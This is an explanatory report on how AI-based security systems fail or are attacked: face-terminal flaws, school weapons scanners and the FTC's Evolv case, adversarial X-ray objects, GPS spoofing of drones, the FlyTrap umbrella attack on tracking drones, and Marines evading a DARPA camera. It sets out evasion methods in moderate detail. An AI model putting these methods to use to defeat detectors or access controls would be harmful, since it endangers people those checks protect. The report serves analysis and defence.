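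Standard severity scores are a poor guide to these flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-3938* (2024), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue, gives the QR-code flaw 4.6 out of 10, or "medium". INCIBE's *CVE-2023-3939* (2024) gives the maximum of 10 to the flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the terminal. A flaw scores lower if the attacker has to be physically present, which makes sense for an office computer, but someone who wants to get through a door has to be there anyway.

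Kaspersky had told the maker, ZKTeco, about the flaws, but as of 11 June 2024 Kaspersky didn't know whether a fix existed. Three days later, ZKTeco's *System Update Notification* (2024) announced that updates for "minor vulnerabilities" in some terminals would start on 23 June. It didn't mention Kaspersky or describe the flaws, though the timing suggests a connection. Owners had to download the update and install it from a USB drive. Some may not have known that the notice applied to them, because other companies sell the terminals under their own names. NVD's *CVE-2023-3938*, the US government's record of the QR-code flaw, lists two affected models under the Smartec brand.

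### Findings from 2025 and 2026

More than 20 similar flaws in access-control products from dormakaba, a large lock maker, became public in January 2026. SecurityWeek's *Access System Flaws Enabled Hackers to Unlock Doors at Major European Firms* reported that attackers could have opened doors remotely, and that the flaws now have patches. The door units used keypads, fingerprint readers or chip cards. One flaw, described in GCVE's *CVE-2025-59090* (2026), let anyone with network access to the server obtain the PINs that people used with their cards and create false entries in the access log, which could mislead an investigator about who had entered a building.

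Researchers rarely get to examine such a system. *Hands-Free Lockpicking*, by SEC Consult, the consultancy that found the dormakaba flaws, says that the equipment is too expensive to buy for a quick study and that the team got access by luck. A lack of published flaws in an expensive product may only mean that few outsiders have examined it.

Official approval isn't strong evidence of security either. In 2022 the security company Trellix found eight flaws in door-control panels approved for US federal government use. Its researchers could combine two of the flaws to unlock any door and interfere with the monitoring, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Eight Zero Days Could Open Doors for Hackers*.

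Other recent flaws involve equally basic errors. GCVE's *CVE-2026-35546* (2026) describes two Anviz devices that accept new software without checking who sent it. On 1 September 2026, ZKTeco (2026) warned of unauthorised access to its management software and told customers to upgrade. *VA-25-148-01* (2025), a notice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers a default password in ZKTeco's BioTime software that the company had still not addressed. BioTime records working hours, so access to it wouldn't necessarily open a door. The dormakaba and Anviz records listed no known exploitation when they were published.

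### How a checkpoint can fail through its records

One of the clearest examples of an attack on a list of authorised people involved no AI. Known Crewmember, a programme at US airports, lets pilots and flight attendants skip security screening. An officer looks up the person's employment status and photo, and a related system checks whether a pilot may ride in a spare cockpit seat. A contractor passes each query to the airline concerned, since the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) doesn't keep a single list of crew for this. In 2024, 77 airlines took part.

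Some small airlines used an outside website called FlyCASS to answer these queries. In April 2024, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry used SQL injection to log in to it as an administrator of one airline. According to Carroll's account, *Bypassing airport security via SQL injection* (ian.sh), they could then add employees without any further check. They added a fictitious employee named "Test TestOnly", with a photo of their choice, and the system showed that this person was authorised for both programmes.

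They told the authorities on 23 April, and by 7 May the government had disconnected FlyCASS from both systems. The TSA later asked TechSpot to add a statement to its article. The agency acknowledged that somebody had added an unverified name to the database during testing, but said no government data or systems were compromised. It also said it doesn't rely only on this database to verify crew members.

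The TSA had argued that the flaw couldn't get anyone through a checkpoint, because the agency vets new members before it gives them a barcode. Carroll and Curry replied that officers could type in an employee number without a barcode. They wrote that the TSA deleted the mention of manual entry from its website after they pointed this out. They could also have replaced the name and photo in an existing member's record, which would probably have avoided the vetting for new members.

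The two researchers changed a live database but didn't try to pass a checkpoint, so nobody knows whether an officer would have stopped someone posing as the fictitious employee. Crew members also have to show identification, and a suspicious officer might have called the airline. But the photo check would have offered little protection, because the officer, or a face-recognition camera in the officer's place, would have compared the impostor with a picture the impostor had uploaded.

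### Why a stolen template is hard to replace

A company whose passwords leak can make everyone choose new ones, but its employees can't choose new faces. Passwords are also easier to protect in storage. A well-designed system keeps only a *hash* of each password, a scrambled version that is hard to reverse, and checks whether

*h*(password entered) = *h*(password chosen).

This works because the two passwords must be identical, but two pictures of the same face never give exactly the same template. An ordinary hash turns even slightly different inputs into completely different outputs, so *h*(*a*) and *h*(*b*) would differ even if the similarity score *s*(*a*, *b*) were very high. The gate's software therefore has to compare the templates themselves, and encrypting the database doesn't help much if the intruder also controls the computer that decrypts it.

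One partial solution is to transform every template with a secret key *k* before storing it. The gate then checks whether

*s*(*T_k*(*a*), *T_k*(*b*)) ≥ *τ*,

where *T_k* is a transformation that keeps similar templates similar. After a theft, the operator can choose a new key and enrol everyone again, which makes the stolen versions useless at that gate. This fails if the thief also took the key and can reverse the transformation.

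Templates from one company's software usually don't work in another's, so a stolen photo can be more useful to a thief than a template. In Trend Micro's tests, the Telpo device stored photos in files labelled with the employees' names, and anyone could get photos from ZKTeco's server without logging in. Many people's faces are already on social media, so the photo alone may add little. A list that links faces to names and an employer is more valuable, because an attacker can use it to work out whose face will open which door. Kaspersky warned that criminals could sell stolen biometric data for use in deepfakes, though it gave no example of anyone doing so with data from these terminals.

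## How well do AI weapons detectors work, and can they be evaded?

A weapons detector checks what people are carrying, not who they are. Detectors in US schools have missed guns and knives and raised alarms over laptops and snacks, though nobody was trying to deceive their software. Researchers have fooled software that analyzes X-ray images of bags, but only in experiments.

### What each kind of detector senses

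People walk through some detectors without stopping. The best known in US schools is Express, made by the Massachusetts company Evolv. It uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of concealed objects, according to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). Ferguson was then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, which sued Evolv that year. A guard watches live video of people walking through, with a box marking where the software detects a possible weapon, Louisville Public Media (2023) reported.

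Other systems look for guns in the video from a building's security cameras. The software labels the objects in each frame and sends pictures of possible guns to a person to check. One supplier, ZeroEyes, checks the pictures at a remote operations centre, and the process from picture to sending police is said to take less than five seconds, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*. These systems can detect a gun only when it is in plain view of a camera.

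A baggage scanner measures how much of an X-ray beam gets through a bag. Each point in the picture combines everything in the beam's path, so the contents of a full bag overlap. Items of the same type also vary a lot and look different from different angles, according to *STING-BEE* (2025), a paper on software for reading these pictures. The software marks suspected items for an operator to check.

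Airports may soon rely on this software much more. Asadria's *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening*, a trade article based on scanner makers' views, describes AI screening bags first, clearing most of them automatically and passing only a fraction of the images to a human. A miss would then matter more, because no human would look at the images of bags the software had cleared.

### Missed weapons and false alarms

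Like the threshold in face matching, a detector's sensitivity setting trades one kind of error for another. A more sensitive scanner misses fewer knives but stops more people carrying laptops.

Weapons, like morphed passport photos, are rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Let *p* be the share of people who carry a weapon, *m* the share of weapons the detector misses, and *f* the share of unarmed people it flags. The share of alerts that involve a real weapon is

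*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*].

If one person in 10,000 is armed, and the detector catches 90% of weapons and flags 5% of unarmed people, only about one alert in 560 involves a weapon. If it flags 30% of unarmed people, only about one alert in 3,300 does.

### The FTC's case against Evolv

On 26 November 2024 the FTC announced a complaint against Evolv and a settlement. According to the complaint, Evolv's Express scanners were by then in more than 800 schools across 40 states. The FTC alleged that Evolv had deceptively advertised that Express would detect all weapons, and misled customers by claiming that AI made it more accurate and cheaper to run than a metal detector. Evolv had promised savings of 70% on labour.

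The complaint's main example was a stabbing in October 2022, which Undark reported took place in Utica, New York. A student carried a seven-inch knife past an Express scanner and used it on another student. Officials then made the scanners more sensitive, which doubled the false alarm rate to 50%, according to Gizmodo. According to the court filing, Express also missed an off-duty police officer's gun but raised an alarm over a student's lunchbox. The Utica district later went back to ordinary metal detectors at the high school.

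In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to catch more knives. It warned customers that the scanners would still miss some, false alarms would increase, and schools might need more staff. It also suggested adding conveyor belts so staff could divert harmless items by hand. The FTC argued that this made Express more like the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to improve on.

A test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security had already found similar problems. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, cites a 2022 BBC investigation that used a private report of the test. Express missed large knives 42% of the time and certain pistols 8% of the time. Evolv had advertised the centre as a "fully independent" tester. According to Ferguson's summary, the complaint alleged that Evolv helped design the experiment and worked with the centre to remove negative findings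 from the report. If so, the test was probably not unusually harsh on the product.

Evolv disputes the FTC's account. In *Evolv Announces Resolution of FTC Inquiry* (2024), the company said the case was about past marketing and stressed that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". This is true only in the narrow sense that the legal charges concerned advertising and the settlement lets Evolv keep selling the scanners. The FTC's case rested on the allegation that Express failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average sensitivity. No court ruled on the allegations, because Evolv settled without admitting or denying them.

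Under the order in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv may make claims about its accuracy if they aren't misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them. That evidence must be tests or studies that qualified people carried out objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The digital-rights group EFF described the settlement more strictly, as preventing Evolv from making any such claims.

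Evolv also had to let some schools cancel their contracts. The offer covered schools that signed between April 2022 and June 2023, except those that had first tried the scanners for at least 30 days or had bought 15 or more. That left 65 eligible customers with 237 scanners, about 4% of Evolv's total. Evolv Technology (2025) reported that 60 of them kept their contracts. Their decisions are weak evidence about how often the scanners miss weapons, because a school normally learns of a missed weapon only if somebody finds or uses it.

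### 4,200 alerts a day in Baltimore

Baltimore's public schools signed a four-year, $5.46 million contract with Evolv while the FTC was still investigating the company, according to Government Technology. School officials later told a city committee that scanners in 27 high schools handled 14,000 entries each morning and raised alerts on roughly 30% of them, CBS News reported in *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, nearly all for things like laptops, cans and drink containers. The scanners had found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun so far in the current one.

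Each school averages about 155 alerts a morning. If the students arrive over 45 minutes, that is one alert every 17 seconds. The guards know from experience that the next alert will almost certainly be another laptop, and a queue is forming, so they probably search the last bag less carefully than the first. IPVM, a publication that covers the security industry, calls this "alert fatigue" and considers it a real problem in weapons screening.

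A scanner only helps if a guard then finds the weapon, so a more sensitive setting can let more weapons through if the extra false alarms make guards rush their searches. As a hypothetical example, suppose a scanner detects 90% of weapons and guards find half of those, for a total of 45%. If a more sensitive setting detects 95% but the hurried guards find only 40% of those, the total falls to 38%. No one seems to have published the real figures for Baltimore's guards.

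Baltimore's officials think the scanners may be deterring students from bringing weapons. A Utah district told KSL something similar, citing a strong correlation between installing Evolv and a drop in weapons on campus. Deterrence is plausible, but scanners might also find no weapons because few students were armed to begin with, or because the scanners and guards were missing them. A school could learn more by having testers carry dummy weapons through the scanners without warning the guards.

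Evolv's scanners find some weapons. They led to the discovery of a loaded gun in a student's backpack, Undark reported. In Rockford, Illinois, they detected five knives but repeatedly raised false alarms over laptops and similar items, according to NBC Chicago.

The false alarm rate also varies widely by location. In a 2024 trial in New York's subway, 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms, or about 4%, compared with 30% in Baltimore. Officers recovered 12 knives and no guns. The scanners may have been on a less sensitive setting, or subway passengers may have carried fewer laptops than students do. A school therefore can't reliably predict its own false alarm rate from one measured elsewhere.

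### What gun-detecting cameras missed and misread

On 22 January 2025 a 17-year-old fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then shot himself. The school was running gun-detection software from the Virginia company Omnilert, but it raised no alarm. Omnilert told Undark that there were cameras at the location, but the gunman had not brandished the weapon in view of any camera that was running the detection software. The company has since advised schools to switch detection on for every suitable camera where possible.

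The gun was never in the software's view, so the shooting is weak evidence about the software's accuracy. It does show how much detection depends on where the cameras are and which of them run the software. Even with better coverage, an alert at the first shot would have left very little time to respond. The software could have helped more if the gun had come into view earlier.

Omnilert's system made the opposite mistake in October 2025, when it identified a student's crisp packet as a gun at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. The school is in a different district from the city's 27 schools. Police officers, several with guns drawn, handcuffed the 16-year-old and three friends, who were waiting for a ride home after football practice.

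The students have since sued the school system, the police and Omnilert, among others. According to their complaint, someone had cancelled the alert as a false alarm more than ten minutes before the police arrived, but the officers hadn't seen the cancellation (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). If this is right, a person corrected the software's mistake, but the students were still put in danger because the correction didn't reach the officers.

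### A detector that used Wi-Fi

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tried another approach, a system called Wi-AI made by the Pittsburgh company CurvePoint. Small sensors near the entrance measure how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals, and software looks for patterns it associates with weapons. In an earlier interview with StateScoop, CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, promised its first schools 95% accuracy and estimated false positives at less than 4%.

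The school switched the system off in 2026 because it kept mistaking binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The district's superintendent said the accuracy was "not near 95%". Smith replied that Hempfield had been a test site, not an operational deployment, and blamed conditions in the building. CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District delays rollout of AI weapon detection system* also called the decision a delay. The school kept its existing walk-through detector, so it had not been relying on Wi-AI for protection.

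The 95% target was not very informative. If accuracy means the share of all people the system classifies correctly, and one person in 10,000 is armed, a detector that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate. Schools need to know the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately. Even the promised false alarm rate of 4% would mean about 560 false alarms a day at Baltimore's number of entries.

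### Deliberate attacks on X-ray software

The failures in these schools were not adversarial attacks. In the Utica stabbing, a student reportedly carried a knife in a backpack without trying to manipulate what the scanner sensed. At Antioch, the problem was camera coverage.

The method used for stickers on road signs doesn't carry over directly to baggage scanners, because an X-ray picture doesn't record the colours on an object's surface. In *X-Adv* (2023), presented at the USENIX Security conference, Liu, Guo and colleagues instead used a program that designs three-dimensional objects. It simulates how an object would appear in an X-ray picture and adjusts the shape to increase the detector's error. The researchers tested white-box attacks on a computer, then black-box attacks with physical objects.

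They also built a collection of X-ray images containing such objects and used it to test a research detector called DOAM. Its *mean average precision* fell by as much as 60%. This measure combines how many prohibited items a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, averaged over the types of item, so the result doesn't mean that 60% of weapons would get past a scanner.

X-Adv succeeded in lab tests against research detectors. It was not tested on a complete checkpoint, with its maker's own software and an operator who could open a suspicious bag. An attacker at an airport would also have to guess which software the checkpoint used, and an attack developed on a different detector might fail there, as most such transfer attacks did on commercial cars.

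*CRaFT-XDet* (2026), which proposes a new detector for baggage X-rays, cites the 2023 X-Adv result, not a new test, as evidence that leading detectors remain vulnerable. It also cites an evaluation by Isaac-Medina and colleagues, who found that crowded bags and differences between scanners substantially reduce detection. A detector can therefore perform much worse at an airport whose scanner differs from the one that produced its training images.

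Using AI doesn't necessarily make a scanner easier to attack. Some airport body scanners use millimetre waves, a kind of radio wave, to form an image of a passenger. *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (2026) tested how well ten methods of forming such images withstood false signals sent by an attacker. Five were traditional methods and five relied on trained models. The trained models were generally more robust, although the attack still affected them. The study covered only how the image is formed, before any software searches it for weapons.

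Scanner makers can at least replace a model once they know about a weakness. The Chinese manufacturer Nuctech told Asadria that it can, within weeks, send updated models to scanners already in use. The company would have to protect that update channel as carefully as a carmaker does.

There appears to be no public report of anyone using an adversarial object to get a weapon through a working checkpoint. A successful attempt could easily go unnoticed, but designing such an object takes expertise and a detector to practise on, neither of which the student in Utica needed.

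## Have AI-enabled weapons and military drones been hacked or deceived?

Soldiers have jammed enemy drones, sent them off course and tricked enemies into firing missiles at wooden decoys. These methods mostly work against radio links, satellite receivers and human observers. There is much less public evidence that anyone has defeated a weapon by deceiving its trained model. The most informative experiments used a military research prototype and camera drones that anyone can buy.

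### Four ways to interfere with a drone

News reports often call a drone "hacked" whenever electronic interference brings it down. That can mean any of four things:

- *Jamming* drowns a radio signal in noise. The pilot loses the drone, but the attacker doesn't gain control of it. Whether it hovers, flies home or crashes depends on its own programming.
- *Navigation spoofing* feeds the drone false satellite signals, so a working autopilot flies to the wrong place.
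- *Software compromise* means breaking into the drone's computers or its control station.
- *Deceiving the recognition model* means changing what the camera sees, so that the software misses a target or chooses the wrong one.

Only the last of these depends on the drone using AI. There appears to be no confirmed public case of an enemy breaking into an armed military drone's software and flying it.

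### Did Iran capture a US drone by spoofing?

In December 2011 a US RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed stealth spy drone operated by the CIA, came down in Iran. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* reported a claim by an unnamed Iranian engineer, who said he was studying the drone, that Iranian specialists had cut its communication links and guided it to an intact landing. He said they had overpowered its GPS signal with their own, so it landed as if it had reached its home base.

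The attack the engineer described required only jamming and spoofing, but other accounts soon described a different kind of attack. Fox News wrote that Iran had reprogrammed the drone's GPS system, and Goldsmith (2011), in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*, summarised the claim as a takeover of the drone's computer systems.

Fox News reported that a senior US official called the claim "ludicrous". Goldsmith, a legal scholar, also doubted it. Several US specialists didn't call it impossible, but said Iran would have had to overcome at least three major technical hurdles and probably many more, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*. One obvious hurdle is that military receivers can use encrypted GPS signals, which an outsider can't forge. Iran would have had to make the drone fall back on civilian signals, or find some other weakness, and then keep the false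 position believable until the drone landed.

The drone's intact condition doesn't prove there was an attack, because a drone that lost its link through a fault might also have come down gently. Iran had an obvious reason to boast, and the United States had a reason to deny the claim. Inside GNSS reported that neither the CIA nor the Defense Department explained the loss. Iran's claim of a real attack is therefore unverified, and it is weak evidence that anyone can capture a military drone this way.

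Six months later, researchers showed that spoofing could at least divert a civilian drone. The US Department of Homeland Security invited Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas to White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, where they carried out an unclassified test on 19 June 2012, according to GPS World's *Drone Hack*. Marine Corps Times' *School ‘Spoofs’ Drone, Warns of Hijackings* (2012) reported that their device cost less than $1,000 and diverted the drone from about a kilometre away. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) described the target as small but sophisticated.

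The attack used the autopilot's own corrections. Suppose the drone is trying to hover at height *h*, and the false signals add an error *e* to the height it measures. The autopilot moves until the measured height equals *h*, so the true height becomes

*h* − *e*.

If a drone is hovering at 30 metres and its altitude reading becomes 10 metres too high, it sinks to 20 metres while its instruments still show 30. *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) later set out the full theory.

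This was a system-level success on a real aircraft, but civilian GPS signals carried no proof of their origin, so the test is weak evidence of whether a military receiver could be deceived. The researchers were mainly worried about civilian airspace, which Congress had just told regulators to open to commercial drones by 2015.

### Why jamming encourages AI guidance

Navigation interference has become routine in Russia's war with Ukraine. Russia launched 188 drones on the night of 25 November 2024. Ukraine's air force said it had lost track of about half of them, probably because of electronic warfare, and that five had flown towards Belarus. Such counts don't separate spoofed drones from jammed ones. Russia also sends cheap decoys among its attack drones, so some of the lost drones may not have carried warheads.

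Small attack drones have another problem, because their pilots steer by live video over a radio link. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance. If a jammer and a pilot transmit with equal power, the jamming reaching the drone is stronger than the pilot's commands by a factor of

(*d_p* / *d_j*)²,

where *d_p* is the drone's distance from the pilot and *d_j* its distance from the jammer. At 10 kilometres from the pilot and 1 kilometre from the jammer, the factor is 100. Directional aerials and changes of frequency help, but the link still tends to fail near a defended target, just when the pilot needs it most.

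Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, partly because of jamming. One remedy for jamming is to replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. The other is *terminal guidance*, in which the pilot marks a target on the screen and software follows it for the last part of the flight without needing the radio link.

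Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, wrote in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of such attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Her figures are estimates, not results from a controlled trial, and crews may use drones with and without autonomous navigation against different targets. Even a much smaller improvement would explain why armies want the software.

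Terminal guidance makes the camera a more attractive point of attack because the drone no longer needs a link that a defender could jam. The tracker may lose the target in smoke or switch to a similar object nearby. A pilot could correct the mistake over a working link, but not if jamming has cut it. A defender may therefore gain more from using jamming and visual deception together than from using either alone.

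Some drones navigate by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. They don't need satellite signals, but snow or bomb damage can make the ground look different from the pictures, even when nobody is trying to deceive them.

### Decoys and tyres

Decoys in Ukraine fooled Russian drone crews, with no AI involved. In August 2022 The Washington Post reported that wooden copies of US rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks, after drone crews saw the copies on video and passed on their positions. Software trained to recognise launchers in similar pictures might make the same mistake, and would make it faster.

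Russia may have tried to deceive recognition software by covering the wings of its bombers with car tyres, which appeared in satellite pictures in 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in September 2024 that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft. Many observers had taken the tyres for crude protection against drones.

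If she was right, this is one of the few known wartime uses of a deception attack on a trained model. The deception needed no computed pattern, much as a strip of tape was enough to fool an old Tesla. But nobody has published a test of the tyres against a weapon in service. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones attacked bombers at several Russian airbases, and Ukraine's footage showed tyres on some of the aircraft. People were helping to guide the drones, so the strikes don't show that the tyres fail against software.

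### How eight Marines avoided a detector

A US military experiment tested disguise more directly. It was part of Squad X, a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop sensors and robots that would warn a squad of approaching people. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former soldier, described the experiment in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), based on the account of Phil Root, a DARPA official.

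Marines walked in front of an AI security camera for six days to provide training data, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. On the seventh day, they had to reach the robot and touch it without being detected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023) gives the distance as 300 yards and adds that the pair under the box giggled all the way.

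The Marines fooled the model without knowing its internals or computing anything. They did things that were absent from its training data, which showed people walking. Scharre calls this problem *distributional shift*, meaning the inputs a model receives in use differ from those it learned from. A human guard would investigate a moving cardboard box even without having seen one before.

The attack worked against a complete sensing system in the field, but the system was a prototype with less than a week of local training data. The account is an anecdote from one of the organisers, without published figures for how well the system detected people who walked normally. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result didn't show what AI could do in 2023. Adding somersaults and boxes to the training data might have helped the system detect these eight men, but another squad could have tried a different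 method.

### FlyTrap and drones that follow people

Consumer camera drones provide better measurements. Many can follow a person automatically. The user marks the person in one picture, and a model called a *single-object tracker* draws a box round them in every later picture. The drone turns to keep the box centred and flies forwards or backwards to keep it the same size.

The drone is vulnerable because it uses the box's size to estimate distance. If the box suddenly shrinks, the drone flies closer, as it would if the person had moved away.

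Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, used a patterned umbrella to shrink the box. The person being followed opens it towards the drone, and the tracker draws its box round a small part of the pattern. Let *r* be the length of the box as a fraction of the umbrella's, let *λ* be the size of the umbrella relative to the person, and let *d*₀ be the drone's original distance. The drone should stop at

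*d* = *λ* × *r* × *d*₀.

If the umbrella is 0.7 times the person's height and the box is half the umbrella's length, a drone that starts 12 metres away would move to about 4.2 metres from the person.

The pattern has to keep working as the drone approaches. A simple design may lock the box onto one part of the umbrella, and the drone stops once that part looks large enough. The researchers therefore simulated the approach in steps and adjusted the pattern so that the box shrank further at each step.

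The paper's claim of 100% success comes from white-box tests on open research trackers. For safety, someone carried the drone forwards along the ground instead of flying it, stopping when the tracker's box had returned to its original size. The researchers counted finishing within 9 metres as close enough to capture the drone with a net, but the runs started at 6 to 12 metres, so some began within that limit. The crash results are more impressive. With the step-by-step design, the carried drone came within half a metre every time for both trackers tested, whereas the simpler patterns never brought it that close.

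The team then made black-box attacks on three commercial drones in flight, with ten flights each:

| Drone | Starting distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Within 9 m in 60% of flights and within 6 m in 30%; no crashes |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Crash in 60% of flights |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Crash in 80% of flights |

"Crash" here means that the drone came within half a metre, close enough for the person to hit it with the umbrella. The researchers suspect that the Mini 4 Pro has checks on the tracker's output that the two lighter drones lack. In a demonstration, they also caught a Mini 4 Pro with a net. UC Irvine (2026) said the team had reported the flaws to both makers.

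These attacks worked against complete commercial products, which is rare in research on printed patterns. However, they are less reliable than the percentages suggest. With only ten flights, a result of 60% is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%. Only one of the team's umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. Its pattern was simpler, designed without the step-by-step method that had produced the best white-box results. Patterns made with that method also transferred worse between research trackers.

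Existing defences would not necessarily catch the attack. Xie and colleagues used recorded video to test one that looks for unnatural behaviour in the box, and it raised an alarm in 60.7% of cases on average. When they redesigned the pattern to imitate the shape of a walking person's box, the figure fell to 2.8%. Another defence, which also checks the person's pose, still raised an alarm in 52.4% of cases after a similar redesign. But an ordinary umbrella set it off in 66.3% of cases, so if the drone stopped following people whenever this alarm sounded, they could often escape it with a plain umbrella.

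These results don't show that an umbrella would stop a weapon. The paper mentions armed drones as one reason to study tracking, and cites a 2024 report on Ukraine's target-seeking drones, but all three commercial products in its tests were small camera drones. A military drone may use a thermal camera, which doesn't detect printed colours, or measure distance in some other way. Pulling an explosive drone closer would also be pointless, because it is already meant to hit its target. The attack matters more for surveillance drones that need to keep their distance, such as those police and border guards use.

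### What the Pentagon tests and requires

DARPA has funded research on these weaknesses through its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception). Researchers looked for defences that would work against many kinds of attack, including ones the defences' designers had not seen. They also released public tools, including Armory, a program for testing defences under repeatable conditions, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches. These tools help developers compare defences, but a defence that protects a public model may not protect a weapon's software.

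A later programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), deals with military systems themselves. It aims to build a *red team*, a group that attacks its own side's equipment to find weaknesses, for AI-enabled ground vehicles and aircraft. The programme covers attacks such as poisoned training data and physical patches. A red team could test whether fooling a detector also misdirects the weapon, which most published experiments can't show. Its findings about particular weapons will probably stay secret.

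The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, revised in January 2023. It requires developers to test whether a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. A weapon must also stay within the limits of time and place its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from its operator before continuing.

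The directive also requires hardware and software to have suitable safety features, protection against tampering, and cybersecurity. How much protection is suitable depends on what could happen if the weapon attacked the wrong target or if unauthorised people interfered with it. Relevant staff must also be able to understand and audit the technology and its data sources. Scharre (2023) notes that this last requirement was new and links it to the difficulty of explaining what neural networks do.

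A change of wording between the Department of Defense's 2012 and 2023 versions may matter for deception attacks. The 2012 version referred to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", which describes a hijacking. The 2023 version refers to unauthorised parties interfering with the system's operation. Someone who puts a decoy in front of a camera interferes with a weapon without gaining control of it, so the newer wording seems to cover deception as well as hijacking.

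These requirements set no maximum error rate and don't name any attack that a weapon must withstand. The people who develop and review each weapon decide what counts as "appropriate" or "sufficiently robust". The policy may also change soon. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva's copy of a Bloomberg report. The 90 days ended in September, but no new version appears to be public.

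### What outsiders can't check

Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether weapons meet even these general requirements. The directive requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed this review, and after the 2023 revision the outlet still couldn't establish whether any had. The answer depends partly on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need updating because people don't agree on what the term means.

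Outsiders also don't know how much US weapons rely on AI to choose targets. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting principles without announcing them. The document isn't classified, but the latest public version dates from 2018, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, another copy of Bloomberg's reporting. The new version describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official said the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

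The lack of confirmed attacks on weapons' recognition models is poor evidence that the models are hard to deceive. Without access to the weapons, outsiders can't measure how often a model mistakes a decoy for a target, or whether an operator usually notices the mistake. The wreck of a drone may not show whether jamming, spoofing, a decoy or a fault brought it down. The side that lost the drone has reason to hide a weakness, and the side that defeated it may stay silent so that the trick keeps working.

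Human Rights Watch (2023) has called for transparent reviews of autonomous weapons. It also points out that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

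## Who has used such attacks outside research?

Outside war, the people known to have attacked these machines are mostly protesters, pranksters, vandals, fraudsters and car thieves. Few needed to know anything about trained models. They put cones on robotaxis, ordered taxis they didn't want and relayed signals from car keys. There appears to be no public record of a criminal using a computed adversarial example against a vehicle or a gate, although victims and investigators could mistake such an attack for an ordinary fault.

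### Stopping a robotaxi by hand

In 2023 an activist group called Safe Street Rebel discovered that a traffic cone on the bonnet would stop a driverless car. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the group demonstrated this on TikTok as part of a campaign against the expansion of the two companies. One organiser told NPR, in a report carried by KQED, that they liked the image of a car with billions of dollars behind it "being disabled by a common traffic cone". Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, described a night when the activists stopped one car from each company in the middle of a street within 45 minutes. In the activists' experience, company staff could reach a stopped car in as little as 10 minutes.

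The attackers deliberately disrupted commercial driverless cars on public roads with a traffic cone. Few laboratory attacks on cars have come close to this kind of system-level success.

People can also stop a robotaxi by standing near it, because the car won't drive off while someone is close. Griffith reported in The New York Times that a man in San Francisco attacked a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other passengers. The man punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. Waymo's support line told the passengers that it would not manually direct the car away while someone was standing nearby. The attack lasted about six minutes, until the man moved far enough away for the car to leave. Waymo called it a "rare occurrence".

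In Los Angeles, five men on e-bikes surrounded another Waymo for about five minutes and demanded that the passenger open up. The passenger said he felt safe inside and thought a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. In 2024, a man in San Francisco tried to cover the sensors of a stopped car with passengers inside, which effectively disabled it.

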